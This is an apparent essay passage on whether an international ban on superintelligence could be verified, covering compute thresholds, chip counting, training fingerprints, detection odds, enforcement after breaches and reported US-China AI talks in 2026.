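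*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close inspection reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Arms control is most likely to succeed when military use is easy to recognise and inspection gives away few other secrets.

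| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Would inspection reveal other secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Easily | Few, since a count and rough measurements were enough |
| Nuclear material | Partly, because bombs need material that most power stations don't | Some |
| Biological weapons | Hardly, because the same equipment makes vaccines | Many, including drug companies' methods |

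The test explains the naval treaty and the failure of the biological convention quite well. It explains the Baruch Plan less well, because the plan failed over who would move first, before any inspections had taken place.

### Does superintelligence pass the test?

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, since its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. But they think a ban limited to superintelligence could work. Building it would require the largest data centres, so a project would stand out from most civilian AI. No country's economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors could look for it without seeing everything else. Countries could help by keeping the chips that run military AI in separate buildings from those used for large training runs.

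The second part of this argument is weaker than the first. Although superintelligence isn't integrated into any economy, the means of building it are. The same companies, researchers, chips and training methods produce the AI that people use at work, and an inspector who examined them would learn valuable commercial secrets. A superintelligence project could also look like ordinary product development until quite late. Vaynman and Volpe's own proposal for an AI cartel, described earlier, is based on the view that civilian and military AI are too alike for normal arms control.

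A data centre's size doesn't show whether it is complying with the treaty either. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A data centre with 100,000 of them would then do $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second and take about seven hours to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations proposed for MAGIC. Satellites can find the building, but they can't show whether its chips spent those hours running a model for customers or training one beyond the limit.

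Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Suppose a country hid 10,000 H100s, which would use perhaps 14 megawatts including cooling, about as much as a large factory. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take them about 290 days. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 32 days two years later. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow more capable AI each year, and a hidden site would become more useful to a country that cheated.

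An agreement could lower its limits over time, but it would then have to cover much smaller sites. The proposed international agreement on premature superintelligence would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so a single violator with fewer could do little. But a limit that strict would also cover many universities and ordinary companies, where Katzke and Futerman's argument about the very largest data centres does not apply. The agreement might also have to restrict research into more efficient training, which needs few chips and is hard to detect from outside.

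So a ban on superintelligence is easier to check than a ban on military AI, but harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Checking it would be like checking the naval treaty for as long as training needs enormous data centres, and like checking the biological convention if that ever changes.

### What inspectors could check

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states that distrust each other could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, but only after a good deal of engineering and preparation. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers.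 Baker and colleagues warn that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined attempt to defeat it.

| What to check | What exists now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Sales records, customs data, and a small number of advanced factories | Complete inventories, access to the factories, and chips that can prove where they are |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, site visits | Ways to learn what the chips are doing without seeing secrets |
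| Power use | Grid records, heat images | Finding smaller sites among ordinary industry |
| Training declarations | Company records that inspectors could audit | Tamper-resistant logs and reliable ways to test them |
| People | Interviews, defectors, spies | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers in every member country |

Verification could start with chips, because few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each factory and compare the total with the number in declared data centres. Recent experience with American export controls suggests that a complete count would be hard. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Alibaba is training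 its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American sales records would not include these chips, so China would have to open its factories to inspectors.

China would also have to declare any smuggled chips, which it won't do if Washington uses the declaration to prosecute the suppliers. Export controls give China a reason to hide exactly the chips that inspectors would need to find. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that countries declare by a set date.

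To check what a known data centre is doing, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but it would no longer match if the developer later changed the model. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the declared training in a secure facility to see whether they lead from one fingerprint to the next. If 5% of the stretches were false, checking 60 random stretches would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false one.

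This would need hardware that neither side could tamper with, and a facility both sides trusted to keep secrets. It also checks only what the developer declares. Inspectors would have to account for all the time on every chip, or a developer could truthfully declare a permitted run and leave out a forbidden one. Separate devices that measure the data flowing between chips might help, since training a large model usually requires much faster connections than answering customers does. But a growing part of training consists of having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

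### How reliable do the checks have to be?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a trust dilemma does not require the near-perfect verification that advocates of racing often demand. A country that prefers mutual restraint needs only enough confidence that its rival is restraining itself.

Suppose Arvia thinks there is a 30% chance that Belmar has a secret project. Inspectors would find such a project 80% of the time and never make a false accusation. If they find nothing, the chance that Belmar is holding back rises from 70% to

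$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 92\%.$$

That is just enough for Arvia to show restraint in the earlier example where it was terrified of living under Belmar's superintelligence, and far more than enough in the milder ones. If the inspectors found only half of secret projects, Arvia's confidence would rise to 82%, which is too low to keep it from racing in the example where it was terrified.

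Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused an honest country 10% of the time, about 23% of accusations in this example would be false. Arvia would then need to check again before doing anything drastic, and each check takes time. Trusted monitoring equipment could therefore prevent both secret projects and wars started over false accusations.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

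Washington and Beijing are far from exchanging inspectors. Their last official talks on AI before this year took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls those talks a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without them.

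Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held the first round in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It expected the next exchange by November. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit, Trump had said of superintelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

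China's account the next day was similar, except about the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. It continued to call the talks a dialogue on AI. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

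Neither government has explained how the incident channel will work. The White House gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. One likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country.

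US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a November speech, he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

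It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, still described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of the exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would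 monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Compliance would be hard to check anyway, because an outsider can't easily see whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's.

None of this limits what either country may build. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting but added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, leading Chinese AI experts rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, favoured safety standards and mandatory incident reporting,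 as in civil aviation.

The channel could still be a useful start. If both countries made their companies report serious incidents, they would have officials who knew what was happening inside the companies, which an agreement on restraint would need. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, but nine years may be too long for AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has suggested discussing chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24. That might help the first meetings, but talks about restraint would eventually have to return to chips, because they are the easiest part of AI to count.

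### What happens after a breach?

Katzke and Futerman expect that enforcement will rarely be needed, because in a trust dilemma neither country gains by cheating a rival it trusts, and both fear a war. They contrast this view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who said in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated a moratorium.

Their argument works for governments with the assumed payoffs, but not for a government that thinks the danger is small, or for a president who values sole control more than his country values winning. An agreement would need a way to deal with those governments, probably starting with a demand for an explanation and an urgent inspection. Other members could then cut off chips and spare parts, or suspend any benefits they were sharing, as in the non-proliferation bargain. They could also restart their own projects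 or, as a last resort, sabotage the violator's.

Governments are often slow even to challenge a suspected violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows any member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so for at least 25 years. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, and the two argued about it until the United States left the treaty in 2019. An accuser may not want to reveal its spies, and it may have other dealings with the accused that it wants to protect. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for this reason, though no rule could have made other countries willing to fight the Soviet Union.

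Restarting a stopped project takes time too. If members kept their researchers and chips ready, a cheat would gain less of a lead. But every member could then break out quickly, including the one most likely to cheat.

### Could inspectors catch a leader in time?

Inspections work only if states can discover a secret project and stop it before it is finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections in a similar way. It aims to detect diversion within about a month when the material could go almost directly into a bomb, and allows longer when the material needs more work.

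Suppose Arvia's president starts a secret project that will take 12 months. In each month, Belmar and the inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it. They need six months to agree on a response and stop it, so they must discover it in the first six months. The chance of that is $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%.

| Chance of discovery each month | Project takes 12 months | Project takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
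| 10% | 47% | 85% |
| 20% | 74% | 98% |

Making the project take twice as long helps more here than doubling the monthly chance of discovering it. An agreement could slow the project by keeping nearly all chips in monitored sites, leaving a cheating state few to use. A faster response would also help, which is a reason to agree on the response in advance.

The chance of being stopped also affects whether the president tries to cheat. As before, suppose he values failure at 0 and mutual restraint at 3, and has an 80% chance of keeping control of what he builds. With a 47% chance of being stopped, he cheats if he values ruling alone above about 7. With an 85% chance, he cheats only if he values it above about 25. A leader who expected prison if he lost office might still take the risk.

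He could also reduce the number of people who might expose him. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of revealing it each year, a project with 1,000 staff has more than a 99% chance of being exposed within a year. With 40 staff, the number at Arvia's closed site, the chance is about 18%. Biopreparat kept its secrets for longer than this calculation suggests, because Soviet scientists had few people to tell and were afraid of what would happen if they spoke. If AI did most of the research, even fewer people would be able to reveal it, so whistleblowers would become less useful as the work became more dangerous.

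Domestic institutions could improve the odds. If the inspectors reported to Arvia's parliament as well as to Belmar, and Arvia's courts protected people who spoke to them, the president would have to deceive his own country too. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. If a system could locate every advanced chip and switch it off, the president could use it to shut down his opponents' computers, so no single government office should hold the controls.

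A president who understood the agreement might not break it until late. He could automate the army and civil service with permitted AI, take charge of the permitted research, and then withdraw openly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, after years of talks and pressure from much stronger countries. A longer notice period would give Belmar more time to respond, if inspections continued throughout.
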